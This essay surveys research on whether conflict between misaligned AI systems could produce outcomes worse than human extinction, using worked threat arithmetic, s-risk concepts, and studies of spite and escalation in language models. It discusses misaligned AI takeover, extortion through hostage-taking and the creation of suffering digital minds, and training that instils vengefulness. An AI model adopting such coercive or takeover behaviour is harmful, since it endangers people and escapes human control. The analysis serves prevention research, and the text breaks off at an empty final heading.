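# Whether conflict among AI systems could be worse for humanity than extinction

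## The question, the outcomes compared and the terms

Some researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could leave humanity in a condition worse than extinction, and they consider fighting between powerful AI systems one of the main ways this could happen. Most writing on AI catastrophe is about whether humans will stay in charge. The argument about conflict concerns a later stage, when AI systems that do not share human goals have taken control or are taking it, and either one of them prevails or several fight.

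An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, even if it has no ill will toward humans. A misaligned system whose goal was to acquire as much computing hardware as possible might kill everyone by using up the land and energy, or might leave a few million people alive in a reserve because removing them was not worth the effort. Humanity gets little in both cases, which raises the question of whether people would do better in a more volatile world, where AI systems with different goals check each other or go to war and humans might escape both outcomes as a result. The answer depends heavily on how one weighs the futures in which that volatility turns out badly.

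### One order or several

A unified AI order results if a single system wins or if several form a lasting coalition. Writers on AI strategy call this outcome unipolar, and call it multipolar when power stays spread among several actors. The distinction depends on the number of rival goals, so a million copies of one model all working towards the same end make up one order. A multipolar outcome can be peaceful; a conflict world is a multipolar outcome in which the AI systems compete and may fight.

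Some people would expect a conflict world to have a wider range of outcomes for humans than a unified order. Under a unified order, humanity's fate depends on one set of goals, and if those goals have no place for humans, there is nobody else to turn to. Among rival AIs, it depends on who wins, what bargains they strike, and whether any of them has a use for people. One AI might want human allies and offer them something in return for their help, while another might hurt humans because a rival cares about them. Nobody has observed such a situation, though, and rivals that settled their differences quickly would turn a conflict world into a unified order before the wider range of outcomes could appear.

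*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) initially presumes that a unified order makes conflict less likely, since a single dominant actor has nobody left to fight, but then qualifies this. The chances of conflict fall once one actor has achieved dominance, but conflict could still occur during the struggle to achieve it. International relations scholars have also disagreed for decades about which distributions of power among states are the most peaceful, and Clifton takes this as a sign that the comparison will not be simple for AI either.

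### A scale with extinction at zero

To compare these futures, an evaluator (whoever is judging them) has to put them on one scale. Here, extinction counts as 0, and recovery, in which humanity regains a good future after losing control, counts as +1. Any outcome the evaluator ranks below extinction gets a negative number, −k.

The ratio k is how much worse the bad outcome is than extinction, divided by how much better recovery is than extinction. If k is 10, the bad outcome is ten times as far below extinction as recovery is above it. k does not measure how likely either outcome is.

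Numbers like these mean something only if they connect to choices. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, writing with Fin Moorhouse, makes the connection through gambles: a near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a coin toss between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than the other future for certain. The same device gives k. Offer the evaluator a choice between certain extinction and a gamble that yields recovery with probability p and the bad outcome otherwise, and look for the p at which the two seem equally good. There

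p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = 0, so k = p / (1 − p).

The value of k is 1 for someone who accepts the gamble only if recovery is at least 50% likely, 9 for someone who requires 90%, and 99 for someone who requires 99%.

Not everyone has such a number. The gamble method assumes, among other things, that some probability of the better outcome is always high enough to make up for the risk of the worse one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that reasonable moral views can reject assumptions of this kind. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes views on which preventing intense suffering has lexical priority, meaning that no quantity of good things makes up for a net increase in it. On such a view, no p short of certainty is enough, and k has no finite value.

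For people who do trade suffering off against happiness, k depends on a factual question, how much suffering the bad future contains compared with the happiness in recovery, and a moral one, how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor call the latter amount the normative exchange rate in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). MacAskill estimates, in draft work that averages over competing moral views, that bads deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If the bad future held as much suffering as recovery held happiness, k would be between 4 and 10. If it held a hundredth as much, k would be between 0.04 and 0.1, and the bad outcome would count for little against the hope of recovery.

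Health economists have used a scale like this for years. They score a year in full health at 1 and being dead at 0, with negative scores for states that people judge worse than being dead. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, explains how they calculate the negative scores. Suppose a person is indifferent between 5 healthy years followed by death and 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in a dreadful state and then death. The 10 dreadful years cancel out 5 of the healthy ones, so each dreadful year scores −0.5. These scores have no natural lower limit, so analysts usually cut them off at −1 to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the average. Schneider calls this cutoff rather arbitrary.

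The result also depends heavily on who is asked. A standard questionnaire distinguishes 243 states of health, and members of the British public who imagined being in them rated 84 as worse than death. When researchers in Sweden asked about 45,000 people to value the state they were actually in, no state was rated worse than death, and the worst scored 0.34 on a scale where death is 0. Schneider suggests that healthy people focus on what illness takes away and overlook what stays the same. This is a reason for caution when comfortable people declare some imagined life under AI rule to be worse than death. The reason is limited because the Swedish answers concern illness, whereas someone who inflicts harm to force a concession has a strong incentive to choose a harm that people do not get used to.

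The zero point also needs a careful definition, because extinction could be painless or cruel, and the AI systems that outlive humanity might fill the universe with things an evaluator considers good or bad. Zero therefore has to mean a near-term end of humanity with nothing before or after it that changes the comparison. MacAskill places misaligned takeover alongside extinction among "roughly zero-value" futures. That is a reasonable first guess for a unified order that ignores humans, but it depends on an assumption about what such an order would go on to do.

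### Suffering risks

Much of the literature on outcomes below zero uses a different concept, the suffering risk or s-risk. Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". They judge significance relative to all the expected future suffering that present actions could affect.

An s-risk is not necessarily worse than extinction, because the definition concerns only the amount of suffering and not what else the future contains. In an example given with the definition, a future contains 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. The event that created the unhappy beings would qualify as an s-risk, but most evaluators would rank that future far above extinction because it has ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one.

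In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorts s-risks by cause. An s-risk is incidental when the suffering is a by-product of something an agent wants for other reasons. For instance, a civilisation might research evolution by running simulations so detailed that the simulated animals feel pain. An s-risk is agential when an agent causes the harm on purpose, out of sadism, for revenge or as a tactic in a conflict. It is natural when no powerful agent is involved, as when animals starve on planets nobody has visited.

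Natural s-risks have little bearing on the choice between one AI order and several, and Baumann considers them the least worrying kind, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. Incidental s-risks matter more, but they can arise with one AI or several, because any system indifferent to suffering will tolerate it wherever that is the easiest way to get something done. Conflict can lead to agential s-risks. DiGiovanni gives three reasons why AI systems might create suffering deliberately. The first is that training might select for a wish to harm others, much as evolution produced spite and vengefulness in people. The second is that an attempt to give an AI humane values might almost succeed and leave it caring about sentient beings in a badly wrong way, which researchers call a near miss. The third, and the only one that requires more than one AI, is that systems with different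 goals might fail to reach a compromise and use harm as a tactic, though none of them wants the harm for its own sake and all would have preferred a deal.

### Two readings of "worse than extinction"

The phrase "worse than extinction" covers two different fears. One is that the humans now alive, or their children, will lead terrible lives they cannot escape. The other is that there will be suffering on a cosmic scale, whoever the victims are. Writers often shift from one to the other, but an argument that supports the second may not support the first.

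The gap between the human and cosmic readings is very large. Baumann notes that even factory farming is too small to count as an s-risk, because the term requires suffering several orders of magnitude beyond what exists now. By DiGiovanni's figures, people kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, while there are roughly eight billion humans. If an AI kept all those humans in misery for the rest of their natural lives, this would be as bad a fate as humanity could fear, but it would probably still not be an s-risk by Baumann's test. Two AI systems might also kill all humans in the first hour of a war and then torment vast numbers of artificial minds to put pressure on each other. That future scores about zero on the human reading, although it may be the worst thing that ever happened on the cosmic reading.

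Artificial minds are central to the cosmic reading. Baumann's examples deal mostly with animals and artificial minds, reasoning that people are more likely to neglect them. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds can suffer, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, and Baumann (2017) points out that nobody has a reliable way to detect sentience in a system very unlike a brain. A reader who doubts that software could feel anything should discount much of the cosmic reading. The human reading does not depend on whether digital minds can suffer, but the two readings overlap if an AI can copy a human mind into software and run it a trillion times.

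The choice of reading also changes k. An evaluator who counts only people now alive compares their terrible lives with the good lives they would have had after recovery, so k can easily be large. An evaluator who also counts every later generation that recovery would make possible compares eight billion terrible lives with perhaps trillions of good ones, so k falls towards zero. It becomes large again only if the suffering is also on a cosmic scale. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, distinguishes astronomical suffering, personal disasters, extinction and the failure to create positive value, partly because measures that reduce one of these risks may increase another. Preferring rival AIs to a single one could be such a measure.

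### Where the argument came from

The idea developed among a small group of writers who give great moral weight to suffering. Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote about astronomical future suffering in 2013, with more or less coining the term. Their own 2016 article criticized the older notion of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 so broadly that it covered both extinction and futures full of misery. The article has one sentence on conflict, which says that if one faction is compassionate and another is not, the second could extort the first by threatening to create suffering.

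Baumann's 2017 introduction listed conflict alongside sadism as a source of deliberate harm, and he published his typology in 2018. Also in 2017, Max Daniel introduced s-risks to newcomers in a talk at a Boston conference, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He represented the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Clifton's 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk turned the passing remark into a research programme. It covers "cooperation failures", including destructive conflict and coercion, among actors equipped with very powerful AI. Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the power of the parties, and that AI systems may differ from human negotiators in how well they can commit to a course of action, alter themselves and predict one another. In late 2026, the Center's *Research*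 page lists two main lines of work. The first, which comes directly from the 2020 agenda, is on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The second is on how training gives present-day language models malicious characters, which is a worry even if only one AI ever matters.

### Three positions

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk hold that when powerful parties with different values bargain, even a small risk that some of them carry out their threats can wipe out much of the future's value or push it below zero. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* partly agrees. Others reply that if a unified AI order would leave humanity with almost nothing, people would lose little in a world of rival AIs and would have at least some chance of recovery. A third position is that a single AI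 order has worst cases of its own, such as a near miss or a lasting cruelty with no rival to interrupt it, so avoiding conflict does not guarantee that the future's value stays above zero.

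## The case that conflict among AIs makes outcomes worse than extinction likelier

An AI system with no interest in people has no obvious reason to make them suffer. But if it faces an opponent that cares what happens to people, it can put pressure on that opponent by hurting them. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a Center on Long-Term Risk plan for testing AI systems, names suffering created deliberately in conflict between advanced AI agents as the organisation's main concern. *Research priorities for preventing threats* ranks threats among the most plausible ways for s-risks to come about.

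The threats in question are compellent threats, in which one party threatens harm unless another gives something up or does something. A threatener normally hopes never to carry out the threat, because if the target gives in, the threatener gets what it wanted while giving up almost nothing. An executed threat, one carried out after a refusal, is a failure for both sides. Clifton compares it to going to war, because the threatener uses resources to cause the harm and may face retaliation or legal action, and the target suffers the harm.

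Threats can produce a future worse than extinction only if a threatener chooses a harm that bad and sometimes carries it out. Simple arithmetic shows how both could happen even if neither side is cruel.

### Why a threat might reach below extinction

Suppose a threatener demands a concession that would cost the target D, and promises a harm of H if the target refuses, with both numbers measured by the target's own values. The target believes the threatener would carry out the threat with probability q. Refusing then costs the target q × H on average, so a target that wants to keep its expected loss low concedes when

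q × H > D.

Suppose D is 10, q is 0.5, and everything the target cares about is worth 15. A threat to destroy all of it, including every human, is a threat of harm 15. The expected loss from refusing is 7.5, which is less than 10, so the target refuses. Killing can't do more harm than this, but a threat of harm 40 would raise the expected loss to 20, and the target would concede. On a scale where extinction is zero, a harm of 15 would take the target's world from 15 to 0, and a harm of 40 would take it to −25, which is worse than extinction.

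A threatener in this position has other ways to get a concession. It could ask for less, since a threat of extinction is enough for any demand below 7.5. It could also make its threat more believable, since a harm of 15 justifies a concession of 10 once q is above two thirds. In general, a threat to destroy everything can extract at most a share q of what the target has, so a target that sees a 5% chance of the threat being carried out would give up at most a twentieth. A threatener is therefore most tempted to threaten something worse than extinction when it wants a lot or when others find it hard to believe.

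Baumann notes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a threatener might, depending on the circumstances, want to make its threat as big as possible to force the target to give in. If the harm consists of running software, increasing the harm might require only more computers.

But a bigger threat can also be harder to believe. If raising the harm from 15 to 40 leads the target to lower q from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected loss is only 8 and the target still refuses. So the argument works only if credibility falls more slowly than the harm grows. Among humans, credibility often falls fast, since few people would do something monstrous over a modest sum. An AI that could prove it had committed itself to carrying out its threat would not have this problem.

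### When it pays to threaten

A threatener can gain overall even if it loses far more by carrying out a threat than the concession is worth. Suppose the concession is also worth 10 to the threatener, and that it loses nothing by making a threat or backing down. Targets concede 80% of the time, and the threatener carries out its threat after half of the refusals. Out of 100 threats, 80 succeed and bring in 800. Twenty targets refuse and the threatener punishes ten of them, so one threat in ten ends in the harm. The threatener still gains overall if it loses less than 80 per punishment on average, which is eight times the value of the concession.

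The targets lose more than the threatener gains. If each threat carried out does 40 in harm, the targets lose 400 from ten such threats and another 800 in concessions. Their total loss is 1,200, while the threatener gains at most 800.

With these numbers, a target may refuse even though its expected loss of 20 is double the demand, because each side is partly guessing about the other. A target that put the chance of the threat being carried out at 20% would refuse, because its expected loss would be 8, less than the demand of 10. According to *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a threatener may privately know how bad it would be for itself to carry out the threat, while the target may know better how bad that would be for it compared with giving in. Whether very capable AI systems would still misjudge each other like this is disputed.

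A threatener might carry out its threat after a refusal, even though the concession is already lost, because it bound itself to do so beforehand or because it expects to threaten others and wants them to believe it. If it always backed down, q would fall towards zero.

How often targets concede makes a large difference. The table keeps the demand at 10 and the chance that a threat is carried out after a refusal at one half.

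| Share of targets that concede | Threats pay if execution costs less than | Share of threats that end in execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 380 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 25% |
| 20% | 5 | 40% |

When most targets refuse to give in, a threat is worth making only if the threatener would lose little by carrying it out. There should therefore be fewer threats, but a larger share of them will end in harm. The worrying case is one in which threateners lose almost nothing by carrying out their threats, because then even a population of stubborn targets does not deter them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, warns that coercion could become easier and more widespread if AI improves cyberattacks faster than it improves defences. Its examples, such as exposing private information or hacking a rival system to limit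 its resources, are mild compared with extinction.

Refusing to give in to threats also carries a risk. Baumann points out that if a target changes itself so that threateners no longer gain from threatening it, they have a reason to punish the change in order to discourage others from copying it. They would do this by harming whatever the target valued before it changed. Baumann allows, though, that a firm commitment never to give in might still be worthwhile. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that commitments can be used to resist threats as well as to make them, as when a government refuses on principle to negotiate with terrorists.

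All the numbers here are invented. They show that a self-interested threatener could have reason to threaten something worse than extinction and sometimes carry out the threat, but they don't indicate how often this would happen. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as open questions which game-theoretic models best fit threats and how well those models would predict the behaviour of advanced AI.

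### How threats could spoil a good future

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the same worry from a more hopeful starting point. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future by trading with each other. Suppose most people want a comfortable civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. The minority could take the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Superintelligent AI would help because it could draw up contracts that nobody can break.

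Binding commitments would also make extortion easier. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all, so she can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he complies, Alice uses the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, which is not true of an ordinary trade.

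Bob can lose most of what he has this way even if Alice never hurts an animal. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so extortion would tend to move resources away from them. They also doubt that law would solve the problem, because the groups might not all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or the system might not last.

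Executed threats do further damage, and a small number may be enough. Let a future in which all resources go to good things be worth 1. If a fraction f goes to carrying out threats instead, and each unit spent that way does w times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, the future is worth

(1 − f) − w × f.

The future's value reaches zero, making it no better than extinction, when f = 1 / (1 + w). If w is 1, this happens when half of all resources go to executed threats. If w is 10, about 9% is enough. The multiplier can be larger if bad things also take fewer resources to make than the good things that would compensate for them. If they take a tenth of the resources and deserve ten times the weight, w is 100, and the future's value falls below zero once about 1% of resources go to executed threats.

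Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider moral views on which value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point more goods add nothing. If an evaluator subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, and bads do not weigh very heavily, they think a few executed threats make little difference and a mostly great future is still likely. But an evaluator might instead limit the value of goods and the disvalue of bads separately. A civilisation spread over many galaxies would be so large that a small fraction of its resources could produce enough bads to reach their limit. If that limit is at least as large as the one for goods, the future is then worth zero at best. If bads have no limit, or a much larger one, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the total to be negative.

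They conclude that most of the moral views they examine are sensitive to executed threats, and that people should try hard to prevent such threats even if this requires some sacrifice. MacAskill's summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, says that preventing threats might be quite hard, and that if nobody does, the future could end up "worse than nothing". MacAskill thinks the prospect of trade is enough to lift the expected value of the future comfortably above 1% of its potential, but he leaves s-risks out of this estimate and calls that "a big caveat".

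The essay works out what follows if a small but meaningful share of future resources goes to carrying out threats, but it does not estimate how likely that is. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not looked into threats in much depth. They also say there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. This caution is understandable, but it means outsiders cannot check much of the thinking behind the claim.

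The essay is also about groups that bargain with each other, using AI mainly as an adviser and enforcer, rather than about misaligned AI systems at war. The mechanism carries over to such a war if at least one of the AIs, or some human party with something to give up, cares about beings that a rival can hurt. If none does, a threat would have to target something else, perhaps a rival's computer chips, and carrying it out might involve no suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not suggest that a single ruler would be safer, and they treat concentrated power as another obstacle to a good future because a small group in control is less likely to include anyone with the right values.

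### Retaliation and spite

The threateners described so far would rather not do the harm, but some agents might want to. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two extreme types. A purely spiteful agent behaves as though its goal were to frustrate another agent's goals as much as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any terms except the ones it wants. With agents like these, no peaceful outcome exists that both sides would prefer to conflict, so the conflict is not a mistake on their part.

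Clifton considers such extreme cases quite unlikely, but a milder degree of spite would still make conflict more attractive. Suppose carrying out a threat harms the threatener by 20 units and its opponent by 40. If the threatener gets one unit of satisfaction for every ten its opponent loses, its net loss falls from 20 to 16. If it gets one unit for every two, its net loss is zero. It then has no reason to back down after a refusal, and opponents who understand this have no reason to think it is bluffing.

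In the earlier example, if the target is certain that the threatener will carry out the threat, a harm of 15 is enough to win a concession of 10, and the threatener need not threaten anything worse than extinction. By making threats more believable, spite could therefore make them smaller as well as more dangerous to refuse. But if the agent also enjoys the harm, it would have a reason to do more of it than the bargain requires.

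In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite broadly to include vengefulness (a wish to harm those who have wronged the agent) and hostility towards a particular group. They exclude punishment that an agent uses purely as a means, for instance to deter cheating. They then ask how someone could build a spiteful AI by accident.

An AI might learn to want its rivals to lose if its training rewards beating others rather than doing well. For example, an agent in a training game might have to choose between scoring 10 while its rival scores 12 and scoring 7 while its rival scores 5. A developer who keeps the agents with the highest scores favours the first choice, but one who keeps the winner of each match favours the second, even though it leaves both players with less. After millions of such matches, the agent might want its rivals to lose even in situations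 that have nothing to do with the game.

Macé and colleagues suggest other ways an AI could become vengeful. Opponents may give way to an agent they know is vengeful, so training could favour vengefulness. An AI that learns from human behaviour could pick up people's habit of retaliating even when it doesn't help them. Or an AI might learn a limited lesson about punishment and apply it far too widely.

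Training can also miss a dangerous tendency. Suppose a group of AI agents learns to cooperate, and each also learns to punish any defector forever. The threat of punishment deters every agent from defecting, so the punishment never happens and training never corrects its severity. The developers would see only cooperation, and the first real dispute after deployment would trigger a response that nobody had tested.

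Human behavior lends some support to these ideas. In a review cited by Macé and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues (2019) found signs that people do not consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that deterrence cannot explain. Several belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment, a penalty far beyond what is needed to keep order. But Macé and colleagues note that an unconditional wish to impose large costs on everyone is rare in people.

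*Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) defines spite as harming another organism to one's own detriment, and reports it in organisms from microbes to humans. In the evolutionary model of *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), spite became rarer as the population grew when selection was strong. If AI training resembled this model, spite would be a bigger danger where only a few agents compete, and many training games have just two players. But the resemblance is loose, because developers, unlike evolution, can change what they reward.

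Experiments on language models give only hints about whether AIs would act out of spite. *neuralFOMO* (2025) had eight models choose between ways of allocating points between themselves and an opponent. One of them, Qwen-3-30B, gave up four points of its own just to lower the opponent's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 made the same choice on every turn, which the study describes as ethically sound but rigid. Points in a game are worth nothing to a model, so this is weak evidence about what a model would do with real power. The results suggest that spite depends on how developers train a model, since some models showed it and others did not.

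*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites an experiment closer to the proposed mechanism. El and Zou (2025) trained agents to compete for an audience's approval and found that the agents also behaved more harmfully. This is evidence that competition can have bad side effects, but not that it makes agents want to hurt their rivals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options open to them. These models are now old. The survey also points out that robust AI systems might avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse.

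The most direct test would be to train an AI on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss, then see whether it acts spitefully elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports work on this, but the Center had not yet published the results. Taylor acknowledges that such a test would provide limited evidence, because researchers cannot simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether a measurement made today would predict behaviour in one.

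### Coercion compared with ordinary war damage

A war between AI systems could be catastrophic for humans without being worse than extinction. If two AIs fought over land, power stations and computer chips, people would die from the weapons and then from hunger, cold and disease. The worst ordinary result would be everyone's death, which has a value of roughly zero, minus the suffering that came first. Some survivors might live miserably for generations, but no one would have a reason to keep them miserable, and they might recover.

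Coercion differs because it usually needs living victims. An AI that holds a city hostage loses its leverage if the people in it die, so it has a reason to keep them alive and to show its opponent what is happening to them. It may still threaten to kill them. In Baumann's example, an AI has learned human preferences and controls valuable resources, and a rival extorts it by threatening whatever would violate those preferences most effectively, such as killing people. If the rival carried out that threat, the victims would die rather than be tormented. Hostage-taking leads to an outcome worse than extinction only if the threatener decides that death is not frightening enough. Judging by the earlier arithmetic, this will happen when it demands a lot or when its opponent doubts that it will carry out the threat.

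An AI might also coerce people because it needs their own help. Early in a struggle for control, it might have few robots and need humans to keep power plants running or hand over access to weapons. It could force them to help by threatening their families. This would resemble historical slavery and military occupation, and could be just as cruel. But it would probably not last, because an AI able to win such a struggle should soon be able to build machines that do the work better than coerced humans.

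Digital people would remove many of the practical limits on threats to cause suffering. Clarke (2022) argues in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* that if AI systems can create digital people, even an amoral AI could have an incentive to threaten to create suffering ones. It would not need to capture, feed or guard anyone, and it could create as many victims as its computers could run, on hardware its opponent does not control. For the threat to work, the target only has to believe that the digital people would suffer, so a mistaken target might give up a great deal to prevent a harm that was never possible.

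Most of the ways a war between AI systems could hurt people end with their deaths. An estimate of the chance of an outcome worse than extinction therefore has to count only the conflicts in which some party decides to use suffering as a weapon and then does so.

### What would make the harm vast and lasting

Even a threat to cause terrible suffering may do little harm if the suffering lasts only an hour. In the earlier example, a threatener could spend up to 80 each time it carried out its threat. If maintaining the harm uses 1 a year, it can promise at most 80 years before the policy stops benefiting it. Cheaper computing would stretch this to centuries or millennia. A longer punishment would also frighten targets more, so more of them might concede, and the threatener could then spend more on each punishment.

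A threatener might instead begin the harm at once and promise to stop when its opponent gives in, as in a siege. It then has a strategic reason to continue, because each further day of harm is another attempt to win the concession. Both sides may be unwilling to yield after losing so much. Two well-matched AIs could remain in this position for a long time.

The harm also has to take place somewhere the opponent cannot reach. Rivals strong enough to bargain with each other are often strong enough to bomb each other's computers, and an AI that cared about the victims would have strong reason to try, even if the attack killed them. Large-scale suffering is therefore easier to sustain when defence is stronger than attack, or when the rivals are too far apart to interfere with each other.

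Human hostages would be enough to make an outcome worse than extinction for humans. An outcome worse than extinction on a cosmic scale would require victims that a threatener can create in large numbers, such as digital minds, and a civilisation so rich that even a small share of its resources could harm a vast number of them.

If one AI defeated all the others, the harm would normally end, because the victor would have nobody left to threaten. If it had used suffering only as a tool, it would put its computers to other uses. Suffering that continues after the war needs another cause, such as a binding commitment that the victor cannot undo or a desire to punish. Macé and colleagues concentrate on preferences partly for this reason. An agent will generally try to preserve its preferences, so a desire for vengeance learned in training could persist after all its rivals are gone.

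## The case for preferring a gamble, and what outcomes below extinction do to it

Suppose an AI whose goals have no place for humans has almost won control of the world. If nothing interrupts it, humanity will die out or be left with very little. Then a rival AI challenges it, and the two may fight. Nobody can predict how the fight would end, but some possible endings are good for people. For instance, the AIs might destroy each other's computers and leave humans to rebuild. Other endings are terrible, but a person could reasonably conclude that humanity has nothing more to lose and should welcome the fight.

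People reason like this in other settings, often correctly. An ice hockey team that is one goal behind with a minute left will usually replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes the other team more likely to score again, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and an equaliser could save the match. The shareholders of a nearly bankrupt company have a similar reason to favour a reckless investment. It might rescue the company, and if it fails, they lose only shares that were already almost worthless, while the company's creditors bear the rest of the loss.

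### Who defends rival AIs, and on what grounds

No published author seems to have made this argument in favour of war between AI systems. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come closest, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is friendly. If many AIs share power, about a tenth of them will be friendly, so humans will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. They tentatively prefer that many AIs share power. They add that even if most of the AIs were unfriendly, humans might have influence as part of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

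This is nearly an argument against variance, because the single AI is the gamble and the large population is the safe bet. If the future's value were proportional to the share of power that friendly AIs hold, both options would have an expected value of 0.1. The large population is better only if a tenth of the power secures more than a tenth of what humanity wants. That is plausible for people who mainly want to survive and live well, since Earth is a tiny part of what the AIs could own.

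The example also depends on the AIs' values being independent of each other. If developers all used similar training methods that failed in the same way, nearly all the AIs might be unfriendly, and having more of them would not help.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that a long, indecisive war between AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty", and they think a world of several AIs becomes safer as lasting conflict becomes less likely. They accept that if lasting conflict were likely enough, staking everything on one AI could be the better choice. The harms they discuss are death and loss of power, but coercion could add something worse, because an unfriendly majority of AIs could threaten the friendly minority that advocates for humans.

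Suppose the friendly tenth can secure a future worth 0.6, but in 5% of cases a rival carries out a threat against humans and the outcome is −k instead. The world of many AIs is then worth

0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × k = 0.57 − 0.05k.

If the single AI never does anything worse than extinction, it is still worth 0.1, and it becomes the better choice once k is above 9.4.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also suggests that a world of many AIs might be the lesser evil. It warns that central control could lock in bad values, attract ruthless people and create a single point of failure. It recommends instead a network of specialised AI systems and human institutions that trade with each other and check each other's work. It lists the constant risk of takeover attempts among the dangers of a world with many AIs. This essay and the polarity paper give little support to the view that a war between AIs is a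 good gamble, because both favour rivals that mostly stay at peace.

### The floor at extinction

The hockey team can ignore how badly it might lose because a two-goal defeat counts the same in the league table as a one-goal defeat. A person who says humanity has nothing to lose is likewise assuming that no outcome is worse than extinction.

Two gambles show how much this assumption matters. The small gamble has a 5% chance of an outcome worth +1 and a 5% chance of one worth −1. The large gamble has the same odds, but its outcomes are worth +2 and −2. Both gambles otherwise result in 0.

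| How the evaluator counts outcomes | Small gamble | Large gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing counts as lower than 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Everything counts in full | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing counts as higher than +1 | 0 | −0.05 |

With a floor at zero, the large gamble is worth twice as much as the small one, because the evaluator counts the bigger prize and ignores the bigger loss. If everything counts in full, both gambles are worth zero. Spread therefore has no value of its own to someone who counts value linearly, treating an outcome twice as good or bad as counting for twice as much. They would want a conflict world only if it shifted the odds towards good outcomes by enough to make up for the bad ones. With a ceiling and no floor, spread makes a gamble worth less.

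Bostrom's well-known rule of thumb about existential risk, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, the main defence of this rule is that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good. If that were true, nobody would need to worry about futures that are far worse than worthless.

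The paper rejects this picture and calls the idea of a lower limit on value very implausible. It imagines a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Someone can let this happen or create a technology that will do one of two things: end civilisation painlessly before the pain begins, or multiply the number of victims by ten. If the original future were already as bad as anything could be, even a one-in-a-million chance of the painless end would justify using the technology. But if ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the painless end has to be more than 90% likely. (The paper's own wording puts the threshold at less than 0.1, which is right for the chance of the larger hell.)

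Suppose value has an upper limit but no lower limit, and a happy society of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and if all of them could contain suffering, the worst future would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best one is above it. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that even a minuscule chance of that worst future would make humanity's survival bad on average, and concludes that limits on value are not a promising way to defend Maxipok. For the same reason, they are a poor basis for the gamble on conflict, which needs a limit on how bad things can get.

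People who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone can still think worse outcomes are possible. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an AI bringing about something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He thinks AI designers should avoid even very tiny probabilities of this. He also thinks far fewer possible AIs would cause it than would cause extinction, since most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill us.

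People can also introduce a floor without meaning to, by the way they state a goal. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to a different essay by Yudkowsky, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of its survival, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that humanity survives and the chance that it does not. Taken literally, this aim ranks a free humanity equal to one that an AI keeps alive in torment, and ranks both above extinction.

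The fact that death ends suffering is a weak defence of the floor, because a hostage-taker would try to keep its hostages alive, and they could remain worse off than dead for a long time. A better defence is that outcomes far below zero are too unlikely to affect the decision. But accepting it means giving up the claim that extinction is the worst thing that can happen, and it is hard to reconcile with gambling on recovery, which is also unlikely. A person who would start a war for a 5% chance of recovery cannot ignore a 1% chance of something much worse than extinction just because 1% is small.

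### The break-even condition

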